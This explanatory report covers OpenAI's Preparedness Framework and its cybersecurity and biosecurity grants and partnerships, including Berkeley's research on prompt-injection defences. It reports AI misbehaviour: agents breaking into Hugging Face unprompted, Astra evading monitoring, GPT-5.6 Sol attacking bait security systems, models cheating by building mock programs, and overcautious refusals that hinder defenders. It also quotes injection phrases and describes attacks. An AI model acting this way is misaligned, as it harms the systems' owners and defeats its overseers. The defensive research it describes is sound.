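# OpenAI's Outside Partnerships and Grants on Biological and Cyber Risk

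## What risk categories does OpenAI track, and what outside work has it supported?

Since June 2023, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has supported outside work on two dangers that its models could make worse: cyberattacks and the creation of biological weapons. The support includes small grants to security researchers, a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory (a US government research center), a summit on biodefense, investments in young biosecurity companies, and free or cheap use of OpenAI's models.

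OpenAI tracks both biological and cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it measures dangerous capabilities and what protections a model needs before release. OpenAI opened its first cybersecurity grant program six months before it published the first version of the framework, so its support for outside work is hard to read simply as the policy put into practice.

### The Preparedness Framework

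OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, named four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources or do AI research without people. Each category had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI planned to score every model both with and without its protections. It would release a model only if its score with protections was medium or lower, and keep developing it only if that score was high or lower. The company called the levels speculative, and the sample scorecard had placeholders for test results.

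OpenAI replaced this scheme on 15 April 2025 with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "research categories" that it studies but does not yet track. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible way for the model to lead to the harm, and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

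OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels. A model now counts as High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and it needs strong safeguards before release. A model counts as Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development. The thresholds for the biological and cyber categories are as follows.

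| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no person involved |
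| Cybersecurity | The model automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | The model, given tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |

The 2025 revision made the biological thresholds harder to meet and one cybersecurity threshold easier. It dropped the 2023 clauses that rated a model Critical if it let anyone create a known biological threat, and High if it helped an expert develop even a weak new threat. In cybersecurity, the first criterion for Critical now requires exploits in many hardened systems, rather than working exploits across all software projects.

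OpenAI assigns a model's level in stages. Every model the policy covers first goes through automated tests, with preset scores that indicate it may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive". Outsiders may take part in a deep dive, which can include expert red teaming (attempts to make the system fail or cause harm, as an adversary would), independent evaluators, or a study in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological materials. OpenAI promises outside testing only when it judges that a launch warrants it and when such testing is available.

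OpenAI bases its final decision on judgment as well as scores. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI also lists contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefense as one of its responses to a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. The matching entry for biology, on public policy and pandemic preparedness, applies only at Critical. On paper, then, the company committed to helping outside defenders at a lower level of danger in cybersecurity than in biology. Neither entry specifies an amount of money, a deadline or a recipient.

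### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release, which can include accepting any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. The board of directors oversees both and can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The group can ask outside experts for an opinion, but those experts have no vote.

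The 2023 version had much the same structure, plus a Preparedness team that ran the tests and reported monthly to the group, leadership and the board. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What has changed since 2025

The 2025 Preparedness Framework still appears to be the current version. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is closely related to persuasion, a category OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The companion also covers smaller disasters than the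 Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its top two tiers for biology and cybersecurity closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. When it announced the companion, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no model at Critical and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reported that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised an approach that would build on the framework and go beyond it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting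 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite. But OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds when it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and the posts from 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* news page include no new version of the framework.

The 2025 text also called for a halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. It then judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model two days after confirming the rating. Whether this honored the 2025 commitment depends on how strictly one reads "halt".

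### Misuse and misalignment

A model can contribute to a disaster through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person uses the model to help cause harm, as when a terrorist asks it about a failed step in making a biological weapon. In misalignment, the model itself does something harmful that nobody asked for, because its goals differ from what people intended.

The second possibility happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skills. There was no malicious user. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model involved. In Constantin's account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

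Developers guard against misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how customers use it, and checking who those customers are. They guard against misalignment by training the model to stay within its instructions, monitoring its actions and reasoning, and limiting which networks and passwords it can reach. These methods overlap, but preventing one problem does not guarantee preventing the other, so OpenAI tested Astra for both. To test for misuse, OpenAI tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard or impossible hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, targeted those systems in 56% of tests, while OpenAI recorded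 no attempts by Astra.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, in simulated settings. It also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers pushed it to. Monitoring is one of the main defenses against misalignment, so this finding makes the bait test result somewhat less reassuring.

The 2025 framework focuses mainly on misuse. A model at High in biology needs secure storage and safeguards against malicious users. Only High in cybersecurity adds safeguards against misalignment, and only for large-scale use inside OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, pointed out this gap. The critique is right about the main table of thresholds, but in the list of research categories, OpenAI gives a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any model at High in any tracked category.

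The same distinction applies to work outside the company. Screening orders for synthetic DNA guards against people who intend harm. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, deals with the model's own behavior. Repairing vulnerable software helps in both cases, since neither a criminal nor a misbehaving AI agent can exploit a flaw that has been fixed.

### What counts as support

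OpenAI's forms of support differ considerably in what they cost the company and what it gets in return. A cash grant is the simplest: the recipient gets money and OpenAI gets no ownership. API credits are prepaid use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface. OpenAI's first call for cybersecurity proposals offered $1 million in increments of $10,000, as credits, direct funding or equivalents. Readers can't tell from such a total how much cash OpenAI paid out. Credits are worth their face value only to someone who wants to use OpenAI's models anyway, and they cost OpenAI only the computing, which may be well below the list price.

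OpenAI pays outsiders under evaluation contracts to test a model or attack its safeguards. These contracts are closer to purchases than gifts, because the company needs the results for its own release decisions. Separately, OpenAI has voluntary agreements with two government bodies that examine advanced models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

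When OpenAI makes an equity investment, it buys part of a company and profits if the company does well. It signaled an interest in such investments before its first biosecurity deals became public. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it predicted that safety and security would increasingly "pencil out for investors" and promised to help bring about startups in this area. The same post announced the July biodefense summit for government researchers and nongovernmental organizations. Convenings like this, to which OpenAI contributes a meeting and an audience, cost little, and their effects are hard to trace.

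Restricted model access, or trusted access, gives vetted users capabilities that are unavailable to the general public. In cybersecurity, the main channel in late 2026 is Daybreak. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak Access program were to get GPT-6 Astra before ordinary subscribers. Under an agreement that began in October 2026, OpenAI also offers verified US government bodies Daybreak Blue, the tier for defensive security work, at half the commercial price, which helps defenders but is also a sale to a large customer.

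### The company and the Foundation

Two organizations use the name OpenAI. The original, a nonprofit founded in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. A restructuring in 2025 turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. According to Wikipedia, the nonprofit has a 26% stake in the company and partial control of it. Below, "OpenAI" means the company and "the Foundation" means the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

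The company ran the first cybersecurity grants, the work with Los Alamos and the biodefense summit. The OpenAI Foundation makes its own grants through three programs: life sciences and curing diseases; civil society and philanthropy; and AI Resilience, which funds technical work to reduce AI's risks.

The OpenAI Foundation and the company are only partly separate. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, so the nonprofit's directors oversee the company's decisions on dangerous models. The Foundation also owns a large share of the company whose risks its grants address, so it gains when the company grows.

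### Timeline

- June 2023: OpenAI opens its Cybersecurity Grant Program.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first Preparedness Framework.
- July 2024: OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announce their partnership.
- April 2025: OpenAI publishes the second version of the framework.
- June 2025: OpenAI announces that it expects models to reach High in biology.
- July 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology.
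- July 2025: OpenAI hosts its biodefense summit.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring.
- October 2025: OpenAI's investment in the biodefense company Valthos becomes public.
- November 2025: OpenAI's investment in the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio becomes public.
- February 2026: OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.
- May 2026: OpenAI publishes the Frontier Governance Framework.
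- August 2026: OpenAI announces changes to the Preparedness Framework.
- September 2026: OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity and releases it.
- September 2026: The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board.
- October 2026: The US government agreement on Daybreak Blue begins.
- November 2026: OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber.

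## What did the cybersecurity grants pay for before 2026?

OpenAI opened its Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023 with a $1 million fund. By March 2025 it had funded 28 projects. It never published a full list, and its main public account names eight grantees. A laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley did the best-documented work, developing defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in text a model reads.

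### What OpenAI asked for

At the launch, OpenAI said it wanted to help defenders benefit from advanced AI before anyone else, find ways to measure how good models are at cybersecurity, and better inform debate about AI and cybersecurity. It also published 16 project ideas, most of them practical, such as finding flaws in source code, patching software automatically, sorting security alerts by urgency, building decoy systems to trap attackers, and moving old code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors. The first idea was to collect and label defenders' data for training security agents, which would help any company that trains such agents, including OpenAI.

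OpenAI strongly preferred practical tools and methods, and it refused to consider offensive projects.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) required grantees to spend the money only on the approved project and barred them from selling API credits or exchanging them for cash. Grantees had to disclose related earlier research and any other funding. They kept the intellectual property in their proposals, but OpenAI could use their names and project descriptions in publicity. OpenAI could end the arrangement immediately if it decided that a grantee's participation exposed anyone to liability or harm.

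The published grant terms do not require grantees to publish results or report back, and they do not let OpenAI veto a publication. But the call for proposals favored applicants with a clear plan for sharing their work.

### How large were the grants?

OpenAI had received more than 600 applications by June 2024. *Security on the Path to AGI*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, reports that the company had reviewed more than 1,000 and funded 28, an acceptance rate of at most 2.8%. The true rate may be lower, since OpenAI's undated *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* refers to thousands of applications in earlier rounds.

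OpenAI has not published the size of any award. If it stayed within the original $1 million fund and gave each of those 28 projects at least the $10,000 minimum, it spent between $280,000 and $1 million, or an average of $10,000 to about $35,700 per project.

Even the higher figure is small for academic research. It usually wouldn't cover one year of a doctoral student's time at a US university, including tuition and overhead. Computing is much cheaper. Training one of the Berkeley defenses described below into a small model took about eight hours of graphics-processor time, which costs tens of dollars to rent. A grant of this size could pay for a prototype or a set of experiments by researchers who already had salaries, but not for a new research group.

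OpenAI seems to have kept the grants small on purpose, since it tells applicants on the application form that a small, well-executed project tends to have more impact than a large, thinly spread one. For comparison, in March 2025 the company raised its top reward for reporting a security flaw in its own systems from $20,000 to $100,000, which is almost three times the most the average grant could have been.

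### Berkeley's defenses against prompt injection

David Wagner's security lab at Berkeley is the first grantee described in OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024). Wagner's group studies applications in which a developer writes an instruction and the model applies it to text from strangers. For example, a company might ask a model to score résumés from 1 to 10, and an applicant could add a line in tiny print telling the model to ignore its instructions and output 10. The attack can work because the model receives the developer's instruction and the résumé as a single text, and it has learned in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

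#### Jatmo

The group's first defense used a model that had never learned to follow instructions. Language models learn to do this in a training stage called instruction tuning. A "base" model, which has not gone through this stage, only continues the text it receives. In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) collected up to 400 harmless inputs for a single task, such as summarizing product reviews, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write an answer to each, and trained a base model on the pairs. The new model learned to summarize reviews without ever seeing an instruction.

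In the Jatmo paper's notation, an ordinary application computes M(P + D), where the model M receives the developer's prompt P and the untrusted data D together. With Jatmo, the application computes F(D), where F is a model that can do only one task and receives only the data.

The researchers tried 13 injections on each of seven tasks, placing them at the start, middle and end of the input. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against Jatmo. The quality of Jatmo's output stayed within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Developers without a dataset could use GPT-4 to generate one. With one real example and 800 synthetic ones, the models reached 96% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality.

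Two choices in the test could make Jatmo look better than it is. An attack counted as successful only if the model printed "HACKED" and nothing else. This probably matters little, because the researchers found only four partial successes when they read through the results of 3,900 attacks on one task. GPT-3.5-Turbo also graded the written answers, including those of models trained to imitate it, and the bias this could introduce is harder to dismiss.

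Jatmo's main drawback is that developers must train a separate model for every task, which makes it useless for a chatbot. The original experiments also used only OpenAI's models. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) later rebuilt the method on small open models from Meta and Alibaba, so developers can use it without OpenAI's training service.

#### StruQ

Wagner's group next tried to protect a general-purpose model. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) borrowed an idea from database security, where programmers stop a similar attack by sending commands and data separately. StruQ, short for "structured queries", has two parts. The first is a filter that puts the developer's instruction and the outside data into separate fields, marks the fields with reserved symbols, and deletes any copies of those symbols from the data. The second is a model trained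 to obey only the instruction field. About half of the training examples are ordinary. In the rest, if an example includes data, the researchers add an extra instruction to it, and the correct answer ignores that instruction.

The researchers tested StruQ on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, using 208 inputs, each with an injected instruction to print "Hacked!". The table shows how often four of the attacks succeeded.

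| Attack | Llama, no defense | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, no defense | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake answer, then a new instruction, in the model's own format | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Another language model refines the injection by trial and error | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| A program uses the model's internal calculations to find a string that works | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

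StruQ stopped nearly all handwritten attacks, with almost no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. The two automated attacks succeeded much more often, although they take more than 100 times as much computing. The stronger one succeeded more than half the time, but it also requires access to the model's internals, which an outsider attacking a commercial service would not normally have.

#### SecAlign and later attacks

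In *SecAlign*, a collaboration between Berkeley and Meta, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for this weakness. StruQ's training minimizes −log p(y_w | x), which makes the correct answer y_w more likely given an input x that contains the attack. But a model with a vocabulary of V words can produce V^L different outputs of length L, so making one of them more likely does little to suppress any particular wrong one, and the model never learns what a hijacked answer looks like.

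SecAlign therefore trains on both the correct answer y_w and the hijacked answer y_l. It uses a standard technique called direct preference optimization, which minimizes:

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that its starting version assigned. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training responds to the gap between the two answers. The loss falls as the model favors the correct answer over the hijacked one more strongly than its starting version did. Developers use the same technique to align models with human preferences, so the method belongs to both security and alignment research.

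On newer versions of Mistral and Llama, the strongest attack succeeded 27% and 45% of the time against StruQ, compared with 1% and 8% against SecAlign. In a larger test with 9,100 different injections, StruQ let through fewer attacks than SecAlign, but largely because it often failed to carry out the legitimate instruction as well. SecAlign kept most of the model's usefulness, but up to 11% of the attacks succeeded, depending on where the injection appeared. The researchers advise against relying on SecAlign alone.

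*May I have your Attention?* (2025), by other researchers, presents attacks that exploit knowledge of a model's architecture to break defenses of this kind, including StruQ and SecAlign. Wagner's group had made low-effort attacks much harder, but prompt injection remained unsolved.

#### How much of this did OpenAI pay for?

The Jatmo and StruQ papers acknowledge OpenAI's support but don't name the grant program. OpenAI is one of eight sponsors of Jatmo and one of nine sponsors of StruQ, alongside the US National Science Foundation, Google and others. The SecAlign paper does not list OpenAI. Outsiders therefore can't work out what the grant added, even though this is the clearest case.

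OpenAI had a commercial interest in preventing prompt injection, which threatens its products. A few months after the first version of the StruQ paper, OpenAI researchers published the "instruction hierarchy", which trains a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. Chen and colleagues describe it as a generalization of StruQ, and OpenAI built it into GPT-4o mini. OpenAI and its grantee were working on the same problem in similar ways, but that does not mean OpenAI took the idea from the grantee.

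### Finding flaws in code

OpenAI supported work by Saad Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini and Ayse Coskun at Boston University to improve models' ability to find and fix vulnerable code. In December 2023, the three and colleagues at IBM and the University of New South Wales published a test of how well models could find it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models on 228 pieces of code, checking both their verdicts on whether the code was vulnerable and their explanations. The researchers wrote 48 of the pieces in pairs, one version with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Another 30 came from real software, including Linux, and the other 150 were altered versions designed to see whether small changes would confuse the models.

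With the best prompts, GPT-4 judged 43 of the 48 handwritten pieces of code correctly. It did much worse on real software, where every model made several mistakes, and the models often reported flaws in code that programmers had already fixed. The models were also easy to mislead. Renaming a function "non_vulnerable" made them more likely to call flawed code safe, and including a command commonly considered unsafe could make them call safe code flawed. Such changes led GPT-4 to a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Google's PaLM 2 in 26%.

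This was useful work on OpenAI's second aim, measuring capabilities, and the researchers released the test for others to use. However, they credit Red Hat and the National Science Foundation, not OpenAI, so the paper is better evidence of the expertise OpenAI chose to support than of what its money produced.

The results also describe the situation in 2023. By September 2025, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* described a system of AI agents that rebuilds software with a publicly known flaw and then writes a working attack on it. The system needed an agent to check for cheating, because the models sometimes built a mock program or planted an easier flaw. A year later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

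### Defending a network automatically

Alvaro Cardenas's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, proposed to compare two kinds of automatic network defender, one that uses a language model and one that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which Cardenas co-wrote, reports a comparison that closely matches the project OpenAI described.

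The researchers used a simulated network with five defending agents, attackers, and ordinary users who sometimes fall for phishing emails. The defenders can inspect machines, set up decoys, remove malicious programs, restore machines, or block traffic. They lose points whenever users cannot reach a service, so shutting everything down is a bad strategy. Each defender sees only its own part of the network and can send the others one byte of information per turn. In the code the researchers designed for that byte, five bits encode which parts of the network attacks are coming from, two encode the level of damage, and one encodes whether the sender is busy.

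The team trained by reinforcement learning scored better than the team made up entirely of language models. It was also about 100 times faster, finishing in 45 seconds on average, compared with 78 minutes for GPT-4o mini, the fastest language model tested. These times exclude training the reinforcement-learning agents. The language models needed no such training and could give a reason for each action, which a human operator might value. But one model misread the "remove" command, assuming that it disconnected a machine from the network, until the researchers defined it. The researchers ran only two simulations per setup, so the smaller differences between language models may be due to chance.

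### The other named grantees

OpenAI's 2024 post gives only a few sentences on each of the other five grantees, mostly about aims.

Adam Breuer's laboratory at Dartmouth College was working on attacks that reconstruct a model's private training data by interacting with the model. Existing defenses usually make models less accurate or slower to train, and Breuer's group was looking for ones that do neither.

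At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stephen Moskal, Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly were using language models to automate red teaming. The model plans a step, acts, reports the result and repeats the cycle. They were also testing models in capture-the-flag contests, where participants hunt for vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. These skills are also useful to attackers, so OpenAI's ban on offensive projects evidently allowed simulated attacks.

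The company Mithril Security built a prototype that runs AI models inside secure enclaves, isolated areas of a computer that even its administrators cannot read. A customer could then send data to an AI provider without exposing that data. Mithril published the code and a paper on the design, which makes this the clearest example of a finished tool among the eight.

Another company, Coguard, was using AI to find badly configured software, a common cause of security incidents. Existing products look for it with fixed and often outdated rules. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, the only individual among the eight grantees, created a workshop and a starter kit that teach journalists, students and investigators how language models work. The training also reached people who investigate atrocity crimes.

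In the same post, OpenAI reported that it had given free ChatGPT Plus accounts to many people in cybersecurity. It planned to extend the offer to its products for teams and large organizations, starting with Uganda's research and education network.

Three of the eight grantees, Berkeley, Dartmouth and Mithril, worked on making AI systems themselves more secure. That is a larger share than one would expect from the 2023 call, which listed 16 ideas. These included the kind of secure computing Mithril worked on, but not prompt injection or the theft of training data.

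### The March 2025 revision

In March 2025, OpenAI asked for proposals on five new official priorities: patching software, protecting private training data, detecting and responding to advanced attackers, connecting AI reliably to security tools, and making AI agents resistant to attack. The first three closely resemble the work at Boston, Dartmouth and Santa Cruz, and the last covers the risk that Berkeley studied. OpenAI seems to have based these priorities partly on research it already supported.

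OpenAI also introduced microgrants, which are API credits for researchers to try out ideas quickly. They suit projects that only need to run a model many times, but they can't be used to pay a student, buy equipment or study a model that OpenAI does not sell. In 2026, OpenAI used credits on a far larger scale, committing $10 million of them to defenders (Gooding, 2026, *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program*).

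### What remains unknown

If the eight named grantees are all among the 28 funded projects, the other 20 have no public description. OpenAI chose the eight for a post promoting the program, so they may well be more successful or better known than the rest. The published information doesn't show how many of the others finished their work, released a tool or dropped the project. Searching for papers that thank OpenAI would not give a reliable count, because researchers may thank OpenAI for other kinds of help, and a business that used its grant to improve a product may never publish a paper.

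OpenAI also has not disclosed how the 28 awards were split between cash and credits.

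## How did support for cyber defenders change as models grew more capable?

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability for the first time. The same day, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders help that its models refuse to give most people. Until then, the company had supported outside defenders mainly through small grants. By September it had pledged $10 million in API credits and then $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, so most of the new help is access to its own models.

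### From High to Critical

The February model, GPT-5.3-Codex, writes and runs code. As a precaution, OpenAI classified it as High, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. In November 2025, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected its models to cross the threshold soon.

OpenAI gave its reasons in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding serious flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI chose a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

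GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, in hacking contests, and only slightly better at breaking into web applications (90%, up from 87%). It improved much more on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. It completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight for its predecessor. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

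OpenAI considered passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the simulated networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones. It therefore concluded only that it could not rule out a High rating. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote less cautiously on X that the model "hits" High.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that the model performed strongly on individual tasks but completed none of the long, multi-stage attacks in the company's CyScenarioBench test. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* described the High rating as conservative.

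In May 2026 OpenAI applied the same caution to an everyday product, treating GPT-5.5 Instant as High, the first Instant model to get that rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company tested the model at a very high reasoning effort, although customers get it at a low one. OpenAI also treated the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High but not Critical.

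OpenAI had more direct evidence for Astra, which it rated Critical in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model was asked to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It broke the operating system's access controls within 12 hours.

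Irregular's results only partly support the rating. Astra solved nine of ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once. It also solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, the kind of target the Critical threshold concerns, so the rating depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its access rules from late November 2026 do not give the two models' risk level, but restrict security work with them slightly more tightly than with the first Astra.

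### How Trusted Access works

Attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same things. A company that finds a flaw in its software, for example, may want a working attack to see how serious the flaw is. OpenAI therefore sorts cybersecurity requests into three groups: low-risk requests, such as educational ones; high-risk "dual-use" requests, such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning; and harmful actions, such as stealing passwords from someone else's system.

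When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, any logged-in user could use its advanced cyber skills, but frequent users of those skills had to verify their identity to keep access. One automated monitor picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second rated how risky they were. In a test on deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 89% of the risky responses, but only 24% of the responses it flagged were risky. A system this cautious will often interfere with legitimate work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described defenders facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

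OpenAI has expanded the program twice. In April it added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak, its line of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as developing attacks to test a system. As of late November, OpenAI ran the process as follows:

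1. An individual, a company or a government body applies. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. A company's administrator has to submit its application.
2. The applicant describes the security work they want to do and provides information that OpenAI can use to verify them. OpenAI also checks whether individuals have hardware security keys, physical devices that protect an account even if someone steals the password.
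3. OpenAI reviews the request, considering the applicant's identity, the risks, the planned use and how much the applicant could improve security for others. Buying OpenAI's products does not guarantee approval.
4. An administrator turns on access for particular employees or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, Daybreak then stays off until the user selects it.
5. Users may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test, and they cannot resell their access or use it to serve customers. OpenAI keeps monitoring them and can warn them or take the access away.

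The two tiers give access to different models.

| Access | Who can get it | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organizations and governments | Older general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, plus GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | The above, plus GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.2 models and specialized cyber models; GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval |

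In OpenAI's tests, Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, an attack that shows a flaw is real. With Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a defender's own systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. However, most Blue users do not get this level of access on Astra, because their organization must also be approved for Red.

Red supports more advanced requests than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests of models on such requests, which included bypassing logins and combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model available through Red, completed 95% of them, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue. One of OpenAI's example requests was for a tool that bypasses the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files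 that can keep a user logged in to websites. Such a tool could be useful to both security testers and thieves. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other models refused.

### The $10 million in credits

In April 2026 OpenAI named the first recipients of the $10 million in credits it awards through the Cybersecurity Grant Program. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), Socket and Semgrep work on the security of the software supply chain, the outside code that developers build into their products. Calif and Trail of Bits combine AI models with human experts who look for vulnerabilities. All four are companies, whereas five of the eight grantees OpenAI named in 2024 were university groups. OpenAI invited more applications from teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

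The same announcement named 17 organizations that had signed up for Trusted Access. Eight are large financial companies: Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank. The others are security and technology companies, including Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Oracle and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI did not describe these organizations as recipients of the credits. European companies joined later, among them Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and the bank BBVA, according to UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?*.

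OpenAI also gave CAISI and UK AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a cybersecurity model, to test its capabilities and safeguards. This testing helps the two governments understand the risks, but also gives OpenAI an outside evaluation of its product. Both bodies had already tested GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI used that model to find previously unknown bugs in open and closed software, and planned to report them to the developers.

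### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

In September, OpenAI turned to organizations that often can't afford to pay for security, unlike most of those in the April announcement. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships. The program, which started in the United States, gives priority to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, and the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software.

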